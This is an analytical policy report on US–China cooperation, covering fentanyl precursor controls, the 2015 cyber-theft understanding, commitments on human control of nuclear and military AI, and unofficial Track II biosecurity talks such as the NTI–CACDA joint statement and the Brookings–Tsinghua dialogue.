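The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded joint research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. The researchers justified the work as a way to learn which animal viruses might infect people. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, critics asked whether American money had helped to cause it. The NIH terminated the grant in April 2020, and in 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years.

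The origin of Covid-19 has not been established. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged a research-related source more likely, but with low confidence, and other American agencies disagreed. That June, a WHO expert group concluded that most of the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals. The group could not properly assess whether a laboratory accident was the cause because China had not supplied the information it requested, including details of work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. As with the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the host government controlled the evidence that could have established the cause.

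This history makes it harder for the two governments to cooperate on biology than their shared interests suggest. American officials who propose closer work with Chinese virologists may have to explain how the new project differs from the old grants. Chinese officials may see a request for laboratory records as another attempt to blame their country for the pandemic.

### Health and science ties in 2026

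Formal ties between the United States and China have narrowed but not ended. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for another five years, but limited it to basic research. In April 2025 the NIH stopped researchers in China from using its restricted databases of genetic and health information. The following month, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern.

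The United States also left the WHO in January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. During the smallpox campaign, the WHO had given the superpowers a neutral place to work and share credit. American and Chinese health officials can still talk directly, but any work they arrange that way is bilateral, so political leaders can more easily cancel it or claim it as a concession.

Some direct contact between the American and Chinese disease agencies has survived. In August 2026 the US CDC still described its Beijing office as active and said the two agencies had held regular online exchanges since early in the COVID-19 pandemic, on subjects including vaccines, measles and mpox. American staff had joined a workshop for more than 100 people who supervise trainee outbreak investigators across China. Another project was teaching local teams to find out why they had failed to detect an outbreak within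 seven days.

The CDC's description of this work gives no budget and few dates, so it is better evidence that a channel exists than of how much the two sides share through it. The channel would be valuable if an outbreak looked deliberate, because each government would quickly want the other's genetic sequences and samples. The International Health Regulations require states to report a potential international emergency to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it, but not to hand over samples. The United States and China could agree in advance on what they would share and how soon. Given the H7N9 refusal and the delays of January 2020, a written commitment would not guarantee sharing, but it would give officials a specific promise to cite.

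## Narrow US–China agreements on fentanyl, cyber theft and nuclear command

A promise to share outbreak samples would resemble other narrow commitments that the United States and China have made. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to hack companies for business secrets, and in 2024 they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have also cooperated on and off against fentanyl, and in November 2026 an American official reported a further understanding on military AI. Fentanyl is the closest case to biological misuse, because controlling it also requires a government to police private suppliers of dual-use materials, though these are chemical companies rather than DNA companies.

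### China's ban of 2019

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from shipments to the United States came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Sellers took orders online and sent the drug by post. China already controlled particular versions of fentanyl, but a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell an uncontrolled version. The Congressional Research Service counts 183 known fentanyl-related substances with no legitimate use, and laboratories could make thousands.

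Xi Jinping promised President Trump tighter control of fentanyl in December 2018. From 1 May 2019, China banned unlicensed trade in all fentanyl-related substances as a class. It defined the class by chemical structure, so the ban also covered variants that nobody had made yet.

The United States could check whether China's ban was working by inspecting its own incoming mail, without entering Chinese factories. The State Department wrote in March 2025 that officials had detected almost no fentanyl arriving directly from China since the ban. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*, citing Canadian customs, reports that seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019. The 2019 figure includes months before the ban, so direct shipments must have begun to shrink earlier. Still, China did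 what it had promised, and the direct trade did not return.

*Stopping the flow* (Noland, Contreras and Rengifo-Keller, 2025) estimates that the ban temporarily raised street prices and reduced American fentanyl deaths by about a quarter over three to five months. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, then climbed from about 36,000 in 2019 to 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023.

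### The move to precursor chemicals

Mexican criminal groups had taken over fentanyl production. They bought the chemicals used to make it, called precursors, largely from Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that some of these chemicals were not internationally controlled, so Chinese companies could legally export them.

Precursors are harder to police than the finished drug. In her House subcommittee testimony, *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) explains that the industry supplying traffickers also supplies makers of medicines, pesticides and plastics. The sellers have websites, sales staff and payment accounts like any other exporter. If regulators add a chemical to a list, traffickers can look for a substitute or another way to make the drug.

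The State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drugs to the United States. However, ProPublica, drawing on a congressional investigation and Chinese records, reports that a Chinese prison owned a chemical company for at least eight years, and that the company was the hub of a group of firms that sold fentanyl products to Americans. The prison's ownership suggests that some officials had reasons not to look closely at the business, but it does not show that leaders in Beijing approved of it.

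### The suspension over Taiwan

China suspended cooperation on drug enforcement, among other subjects, in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It kept its 2019 ban, which was domestic law, but stopped official contact on drug enforcement, including the exchange of information about suspects and shipments.

Cooperation was already deteriorating before the visit. In 2020 the United States restricted exports to a Chinese police forensic institute because of alleged abuses in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that the institute was part of their work against fentanyl. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume cooperation, the United States lifted the restriction, so China gained a concession for resuming work it had once done without it.

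A joint working group first met in Beijing in January 2024. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), China arrested about 300 people after the agreement and moved to restrict roughly 55 more synthetic substances. The Chinese embassy told the newspaper the government had closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025, and that about 160,000 advertisements had been removed.

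Outsiders cannot confirm those totals, but they have better evidence for one case. American prosecutors charged the company Hubei Aoks and several of its employees in 2024. The US Department of Justice said Chinese police had told it of arrests and the company's dissolution. But an employee of another Hubei chemical manufacturer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that their own company still sold controlled chemicals to foreign customers, and that doing so was "not much trouble".

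### The tariff bargain

President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl in February 2025 and doubled it in March. China replied that the real problem was American demand and that the tariffs had damaged cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, Trump cut the tariff back to 10%. The White House said China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and restrict others worldwide.

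China's main fentanyl controls have tended to come around the time of diplomatic events (dates from Liu and from Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.*, 2026).

| Date of control | What China controlled | Nearest high-level talks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | All fentanyl-type drugs, as a class | Trump–Xi meeting in Buenos Aires, December 2018 |
| September 2024 | Seven chemicals, including three fentanyl precursors | Working group meetings from January 2024 |
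| July 2025 | Two more fentanyl precursors | Trade talks in Geneva and London, May and June 2025 |
| November 2025 | Exports of 13 chemicals to the US, Canada and Mexico | Trump–Xi meeting in South Korea, October 2025 |
| May 2026 | Exports of three more (16 in all) | Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing, the week before |
| September 2026 | Exports of two more (18 in all) | Trump–Xi meeting in Washington, days later |

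China's controls of 2024 and 2025 were partly overdue. UN members had put the three fentanyl precursors under international control in 2022, which already obliged China to follow, but it completed the UN list only in July 2025. A government can therefore get diplomatic credit for doing what it was already obliged to do.

The export permits are more like contingent cooperation, since China introduced them as part of a deal. But China kept them after the US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026, and then extended the list twice. It may have wanted summits to go well, feared new tariffs, or come to see the controls as easy to maintain.

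The permits also have a gap. Liu notes that exporters did not need the same permission to send the 13 original chemicals to other countries, so a trafficker could try to route a shipment through one of those countries.

### Enforcement in 2026

In 2026, cooperation extended beyond adding substances to control lists to include a joint investigation. According to Chinese police cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026), the case with the FBI began in May, when the US side passed on information about two Chinese suspects. Police linked the suspects to their own investigation and arrested 21 people in August. The case involved chemicals for synthetic cannabinoids, which dealers had supplied to American prisons. The chemicals were not on China's control lists, so a regulator that checked only listed substances would have missed them.

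In another, slower case, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) provided information in 2023 that a Chinese court used to convict two men of trafficking precursors in August 2026. China also issued guidelines in September for courts on convictions and sentencing in fentanyl cases.

The State Department's 2025 report called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" and said that in many instances China had not acted against companies selling unlisted precursors. Liu would judge cooperation by how many export licences China refuses, how many shipments its customs officers seize, and how many sellers it prosecutes or cuts off from payment. China publishes little of this in a form other governments could check. The United States also sees less of the trade itself because the DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024.

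### How much of the fall in deaths China can claim

American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell to 47,735 in 2024 and, provisionally, to 37,393 in 2025, 52% below the peak. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues suggest that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", caused much of the early decline.

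Their best evidence comes from Canada. Canadian criminals largely make their own fentanyl, so pressure on Mexican cartels should not affect them, and Canada has a very different drug policy. Yet deaths fell in both countries at about the same time. Both sets of producers depended on Chinese precursors. In the United States, the purity of seized fentanyl also fell, and Reddit users began to complain of shortages more often in mid-2023.

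However, deaths began to fall several months before the November 2023 agreement. Keith Humphreys, one of the researchers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that China may have started its crackdown earlier. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug policy specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubts this, because relations were tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement. If Humphreys is right, China acted while cooperation was officially suspended, and the agreement may have helped to sustain the decline but did not start it.

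A later analysis, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the purity evidence by comparing national purity figures with deaths in four regions. Between July 2022 and September 2023, purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%. If purity drove deaths, they should have risen in every region, but the monthly death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9%.

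Over the following year, fentanyl purity fell by more than half, and overdose death rates fell by 44–49% in every region. These declines are consistent with a supply shock, but their timing may be coincidental. Dasgupta and colleagues found that deaths also moved with inflation and consumer confidence, which have no direct effect on overdoses. In Toronto, deaths began to decline well before purity did.

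The DEA's purity samples are also a poor guide to what users were buying, because in 2023 and 2024 the agency concentrated on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer. This sampling problem weakens the case for a supply shock, but it also limits the reanalysis, since flawed national data could hide a real shortage. The online complaints and the parallel decline in Canada still need an explanation.

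Seizure data cannot settle the argument either. Seizures had fallen 37% by the end of 2024, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026). In Arizona, where officers make about a third of all border fentanyl seizures, the weight seized at ports of entry fell another 30% between fiscal years 2025 and 2026. But the Arizona Daily Star's *CBP touts lower migrant crossings; fentanyl seizures drop* reports that the number of seizures rose by about 10%, so smugglers apparently sent smaller loads.

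Less fentanyl may be crossing the US–Mexico border, or fewer people may be searching for it. The Trump administration moved thousands of federal agents from drug cases to immigration, and a senior drug enforcement official told the Inter-American Dialogue, "we're not looking anymore". Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, says the amount of fentanyl crossing the border has fallen 76% and credits her government's raids on laboratories, according to Expansión Política's *El decomiso de drogas en la frontera México-EU crece 30%* (2026).

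Other causes certainly contributed to the decline in deaths. Health workers distributed more naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and fewer people were starting to use opioids. A war inside the Sinaloa cartel disrupted a major producer from 2024. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* links the falling share of fentanyl in drug seizures to only 9.2% of the decline. Fentanyl's share of seizures is a rough measure of supply, so a shortage could have accounted for more of the decline than that.

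China's controls probably contributed to the decline, but nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how many lives they saved. Jonathan Caulkins, who worked on the supply-shock study, is puzzled that traffickers have not found another source of precursors. American intelligence agencies already name India as a source. The effect could fade, as it did after 2019, even if China keeps every promise.

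### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

Under the cyber agreement, the two governments were to restrain their own agencies. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi declared that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets and other business information to give companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and set up regular ministerial talks.

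The promise did not cover spying for national security. American officials suspected China of recently stealing the personnel records of about 21 million people from the US government, but a theft of that kind would not have broken the promise. China had resisted the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. It accepted the distinction after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and prepared sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

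Intrusions fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed operated from China or served Chinese interests. It counted about 60 network break-ins by them in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye thought that American pressure had contributed to the decline, along with Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private gain.

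A security company can count only the break-ins it detects, so hackers who become more careful can appear to have stopped. CrowdStrike, another American company, reported attempts against technology and pharmaceutical firms within weeks of the promise. Over the next few years, much of the activity moved from army units to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, and its contractors. Their operations were fewer and harder to detect. One group broke into companies that managed other firms' computer systems, which gave it a way into many firms' systems at once. The United States charged two Chinese men over that campaign in December 2018 and said they had worked with the ministry. China denied the accusation.

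No single event ended the understanding. The two governments reaffirmed it in October 2017, but by November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreed limits. The United States had by then imposed tariffs on China, partly over the theft of technology, so Beijing had less to gain from restraint. The rule was also hard to apply because it depended on intent. A stolen aircraft design could help both an air force and a state-owned manufacturer, so an investigator who traced the theft would still have to show whom the thieves meant to benefit. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness because it also makes legality depend on purpose.

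### Human control of nuclear weapons

In a brief statement in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment and also agreed to develop military AI prudently.

The US–China statement on nuclear command did not define human control. Either country could still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack, choose targets or recommend a response. A commander who had six minutes to decide and approved whatever the computer recommended would still formally have made the decision. The United States gave up nothing, because its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in the loop. In China's case, the statement mattered mainly because Xi had publicly endorsed the principle.

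Satellite photographs of a missile silo cannot show whether software has the authority to launch the missile. To check, inspectors would need access to the most secret command systems in either country, and engineers could change the code after the inspectors left. Outsiders can observe only public policy. In December 2024, for example, the US Congress wrote into law that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

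Neither government has renounced the statement, and nobody has shown that either has broken it. But China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so the two sides had no regular forum to define its terms. The understanding may last simply because neither leader wants to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. If so, it reassures each side only to the extent that side already believed this about the other.

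### The reported understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after their governments announced the SI Dialogue. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from him, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

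The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second might apply only to the order that sent a fleet of drones into battle. "Involved" is also weaker than the 2024 wording, "control", because someone who watches a screen could count as involved. Bessent did not say what would count as a major operation.

VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contained the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which could mean military AI or AI generally. In 2024 outsiders could compare what the two governments published, but this time they cannot be sure that China accepted the commitment Bessent described.

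President Trump spoke separately of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), and the White House did not immediately answer a request for more detail. The American defence secretary had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The new command is compatible with the promise to keep a person involved in major decisions, but it shows that the promise was never going to stop the expansion of military AI.

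Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He wants governments to work through specific cases in which an AI error could start or escalate a war. Until they do, observers would struggle to tell whether an action was a violation.

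### Where the comparison with biology fails

Fentanyl kills far more people in the United States than in China, so China's fentanyl controls bring it little direct benefit and mostly help its rival. Beijing therefore has reason to ask for something in return, and it can stop cooperating with little harm to its own public. DNA rules also protect people in China, which gives Beijing more reason to keep them in force during a dispute.

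China's ban on fentanyl survived the 2022 suspension of cooperation, but the exchange of information stopped. This suggests that contact between officials is more vulnerable than domestic rules. The United States would depend on such contact if it wanted China's help to trace a suspicious DNA customer.

Officials also get regular evidence about fentanyl from monthly death counts, seized drugs and prices, yet researchers still disagree about what China's controls achieved. Biological attacks are so rare that ten years without one could mean either that the safeguards had worked or that nobody had tried. Governments would have to judge the safeguards directly, for instance by testing whether suppliers refuse dangerous orders.

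Partial success is also worth less in biology. A control that halves the supply of fentanyl could save tens of thousands of lives a year, but a single missed order could be enough for a pathogen that spreads from person to person. However, a refusal is more likely to stop a would-be attacker than a drug trafficker, because traffickers have millions of paying customers and can afford to keep searching for new suppliers, while an attacker has no such income.

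The cyber and nuclear promises are further from the biological problem than the fentanyl one, because they concern what governments do themselves. A president can order an intelligence agency to stop hacking, or can refuse to automate launch decisions. Keeping a promise about DNA or AI models would require regulators who know the industry, companies that follow the rules and officials who keep checking after the summit.

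## Unofficial US–China talks on biosecurity

Private experts from the United States and China have begun to work out what government commitments on DNA orders or AI models should contain. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published a joint statement on biosecurity after nearly two years of Track II talks. Two older projects address some of the same issues. Chinese and American institutions helped write a set of guidelines for biologists in 2021, and the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

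### How a Track II dialogue works

One organisation in each country usually hosts the talks. The two hosts agree on a subject, raise money and invite their own delegations. They favour retired officials, who understand how governments make decisions and still know people in office. The American delegation to one security dialogue in Beijing included Stephen Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting. Talks on biosecurity also need working scientists and people from industry.

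The funder and venue affect how independent the talks look. Brookings and Tsinghua met in neutral countries with money from two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

Participants normally speak off the record, so a scientist can try out a compromise without being quoted in the press. The hosts may still publish a text that both sides have approved. In October 2025, for example, delegates held four days of confidential talks in Beijing on the digital economy. The resulting *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, lists the delegates and what they accepted, but not what they argued about.

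Afterwards, participants tell officials what they heard. Americans typically give briefings and write private memos, while Chinese institutes write reports for the ministries they work with. Visitors sometimes meet officials directly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* describes a dialogue combined with such meetings in October 2025. Either government can then take up an idea without admitting where it came from, which is convenient for officials but makes Track II's influence hard to trace.

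### Why Chinese participants are close to the state

CACDA is formally a non-governmental organisation, but in China such organisations generally need a government sponsor to supervise them. The leading universities belong to the state, and academics often need permission to discuss security matters with foreigners. Former officials run some of the institutes. Fu Ying, who founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), had been a vice foreign minister. Tianjin University describes its biosecurity centre as the first Chinese non-governmental organisation to gain recognition under the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also credits two ministries with supporting the centre's work on a code for biologists.

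American participants are freer than Chinese participants to disagree with their own government, though some receive funding from it. The US State Department, for example, funded the American side of the work on the 2021 guidelines.

Because CACDA is close to the Chinese state, it would be unlikely to sign a text that the foreign ministry strongly opposed. Its signature is therefore some evidence of what Beijing could accept, but the evidence is weak because the ministry may tolerate a sentence that commits it to nothing. An American signature is even weaker evidence of the US government's position, particularly if the delegates served under an earlier president.

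### The talks between NTI and CACDA

More than 20 experts from universities, industry and private organisations met online on 2 April 2024. According to NTI, they focused on defining key terms, comparing how the two countries oversee dual-use research, and looking for ways to cooperate. Definitions needed attention because the usual Chinese term, *shengwu anquan*, covers both biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse).

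The group met online again on 14 and 15 January 2025. NTI lists the themes as oversight of dual-use research, DNA screening, safeguards at the intersection of AI and biology, and the training of younger specialists. The hosts then planned an in-person meeting, which took place in Beijing that November.

The result was NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). Its two signatories were the co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general. They ask "the international community" to do seven things:

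1. Treat the prevention of biological misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority.
2. Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those that involve AI, and find practical ways to reduce them.
3. Invest in biosecurity technology, including safeguards that keep AI tools for biology from misuse.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the customers who place them.
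5. Support experts who jointly write standards for overseeing dual-use research.
6. Develop national and international frameworks against "mirror life", which nobody should ever create.
7. Train the next generation of biosecurity leaders through exchanges, workshops and further dialogues.

Four of the seven points match the themes of January 2025, so the Beijing meeting mostly turned an existing agenda into agreed language. In the fourth point, the most concrete, an American group and a Chinese group with ties to the foreign ministry agreed that screening should be compulsory and that suppliers should check the buyer as well as the sequence. They added that the rules should fit each country's laws and practices. This wording suits demonstrated cooperation because each government could write its own rule without waiting for a treaty.

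The wording also does not solve the weakest-link problem, because NTI and CACDA set no deadline or common standard and propose no way for either country to check whether the other's suppliers comply. The third point is even vaguer. It does not specify a test that an AI model should pass, and it does not mention open-weight models, where China would probably have to give up the most to reach agreement.

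The statement binds no government, and the people who wrote it had no power to make it binding. But they also chose to address everyone instead of Washington and Beijing, which makes it easy for both governments to leave the work to others. They avoided the most divisive subjects by limiting the statement to non-state actors and accidents. It does not mention state weapons programmes, the Biological Weapons Convention or the origin of COVID-19. These omissions probably made agreement possible, but they also mean the agreement does not show whether the same people could have settled anything about military laboratories.

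### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life overwhelmingly uses one form of each. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and doing so would probably take many more years of research.

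Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them either. A group of scientists described these dangers in December 2024 in a *Science* article and a long technical report. According to the biosecurity newsletter Pandora Report (2026), several conferences have since discussed the subject, and another is planned for Singapore in September 2026.

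A ban on mirror life is easy for rivals to promise because neither country would have to give up an existing weapon or product, and an organism that escaped could harm both. In terms of the earlier game, each side loses almost nothing by acting. But a single laboratory anywhere could create such an organism even if all others refrained, so the ban would eventually have to cover many more countries.

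Regulators would also have to decide which steps between making mirror-image molecules and creating a living mirror-image cell to prohibit. Chemists already make such molecules for legitimate reasons. The body breaks some of them down slowly, so they may make longer-lasting drugs. NTI and CACDA agree that creating mirror-image cells should be avoided, but they leave the question of where research should stop to later frameworks.

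### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin guidelines grew out of a model code of conduct for biologists drafted by scholars at Tianjin University. China and Pakistan submitted the code to a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021), in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*, recall that a former chair of the treaty's annual meetings suggested the name after a 2018 workshop in the city.

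In January 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies, joined Tianjin University to develop the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. They held online workshops in April and May with more than 20 scientists from at least 15 countries. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* records that the drafters stayed in close touch with the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department. The State Department also supported the American team, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines in July.

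The text has ten voluntary guidelines. Under them, scientists should consider possible misuse at every stage of research and weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do (Bugos, 2021, *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*). Universities, funders and regulators should monitor research for risks and make sure that nobody uses their equipment or expertise to cause harm. The guidelines are not specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a laboratory complies.

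China and Pakistan presented the guidelines to the treaty's members that September, a week after American intelligence agencies published a summary of their divided views on the origin of COVID-19. The State Department told Bugos that the academies' endorsement was "an excellent first step" but did not comment on China's decision to present the guidelines. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference, China and Pakistan asked the members to endorse the guidelines.

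The decisions in the BWC's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) do not mention the guidelines. This does not necessarily mean that members disliked them. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, explains that the conference failed to agree on a final declaration, and many other proposals therefore were not adopted either. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the guidelines "put forward by China" had received wide support, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022).

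Since then the proposed wording has become weaker. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), members would "welcome" the guidelines as one of several useful models. CBW Events reported that by the August 2026 dispute the draft used only "acknowledge", and that Iran proposed "take note". That session adopted only a procedural report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that another revision of the draft followed a few days later, so the members may still reach an agreement.

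The State Department had partly funded the project that its diplomats were now trying to remove from the draft. A different president was in office by then, and CBW Events reports no reason given by the United States. A plausible explanation is that the guidelines had come to look like a Chinese achievement. They are named after a Chinese city, grew out of a Chinese proposal and had Chinese diplomats as their main sponsors. If the academies had remained the guidelines' public face, the credit might have gone to them as a neutral party, as it did to the World Health Organization in the smallpox campaign.

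NTI and CACDA's statement has a more neutral title but carries a similar risk. If one government adopts it as a diplomatic initiative, officials in the other may oppose sentences that their own country's experts helped write.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began their talks in October 2019 and continued them through the pandemic and two changes of American president. The talks first covered military AI. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, they produced parallel glossaries, in which each side defines AI terms, and agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions.

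In January 2026 four participants published essays on misuse by non-state actors. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, considers biological weapons a particularly concerning case and proposes three steps:

- The two countries could agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, so that a would-be attacker could not simply switch to the less restrictive country's products.
- They could share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests.
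- They could set up a hotline for a crisis in which, for instance, a terrorist group disguises an attack to look like the other country's work.

The second step would be harder in biology than it sounds, because if the names belonged to state-linked scientists, as in several of Anthropic's cases, the government receiving them might see the message as an accusation.

Michael O'Hanlon, the other American contributor, supports Chan's proposals and also proposes checking who may use advanced tools for making DNA. He doubts that such measures would be enough while the major powers are preparing to use advanced technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist, although keeping to a narrow subject is supposed to avoid disputes of this kind.

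Qi Haotian, one of the two Chinese contributors, accepts Chan's main argument on the condition that cooperation deals with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and leaves room for economic development. Qi would begin with each country adopting its own safeguards on what models reveal about chemistry and biology, along with limited technical exchanges and joint exercises based on hypothetical scenarios. This is close to Matt Sheehan's idea of "AI safety in parallel". Both Qi and the fourth contributor, Zheng Lefeng, oppose broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. Zheng warns against "comprehensive technology denial regimes".

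Zheng thinks cooperation between two countries is necessary but far from sufficient, because attackers can look for the least regulated system anywhere. Nuclear controls worked partly by restricting rare materials, and AI has no equivalent. Zheng therefore wants the United States and China to agree on "red lines" and then take them to the United Nations.

All four agree that terrorists should not get help from AI. They say much less about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards that common guidelines would require. If the guidelines covered only models that companies run on their own servers, they would apply to most leading American products but not to many Chinese ones. If they also covered open-weight models, they might become the kind of broad restriction the two Chinese authors reject.

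### What the talks have changed in official policy

The official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024 is the best candidate for a direct effect of the unofficial talks. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped lay the groundwork for it. But Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre and has taken part in the dialogue, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded that summer. He says the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. So even if the private talks helped bring the meeting about, they may not have made it useful.

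The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons is another possible case. The experts may have helped with the wording or shown each government that the other would accept the statement, but the principle was already American policy.

The evidence of influence is thinner for biology. Treasury Secretary Bessent's language about "nonstate actors" in May 2026 resembles both the Brookings essays and the NTI–CACDA statement, but government documents had described the danger long before. There is no public sign that either government has adopted any of the seven points because of the statement. In June, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) welcomed the presidents' decision to begin an official AI dialogue. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS suggests misuse by non-state actors as one subject for that dialogue. The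 institute is well connected, and scholars are clearly trying to shape the agenda, but this is still only a proposal.

Private experts have changed policy before by doing something that governments could observe. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, before their governments had agreed to do so. This showed that Moscow would let Americans collect data there. The biosecurity talks have produced agreed text but no comparable demonstration. A joint exercise could test whether suppliers in both countries notice the same suspicious customer. This would be closer to the 1986 example and would not require anyone to enter a military laboratory.

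### The dispute over their value

Hass says he has met scepticism about Track II inside and outside government. The simplest complaint is that the participants have no authority. They can agree on compulsory screening quickly because none of them has to write the regulation, pay for it or defend it to a DNA company.

The choice of participants also makes agreement easier. People who think the talks are pointless or dangerous rarely join them, and hosts have little reason to invite someone who will block the final statement. In Jay Kimmel's panel, the Track II group was more hopeful than the former officials, which is consistent with this concern. Agreement among people who favour cooperation may be weak evidence of what their governments would accept.

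Some critics also fear that one side learns more than the other. An American scientist may speak freely about which safeguards work, while a Chinese colleague keeps to the official position and later reports to a ministry. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because the talks are confidential. The risk would be greatest if experts compared detailed tests of a model's biological abilities. NTI's published agendas focus on policy, which reduces this risk but also leaves out some of the hardest technical questions.

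David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, acknowledges in the podcast that the participants are not the government. He thinks this is useful because governments can deny any connection with an idea that turns out badly. He also thinks serving officials rely on others to explore the options because they lack the time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies". He compares the process to a United Nations group of cybersecurity experts, whose conclusions governments could use or ignore.

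His argument is persuasive for ideas that officials have not had time to develop. It is weaker where both governments understand the options but hesitate because of what they would have to give up, as may be true of limits on open-weight models.

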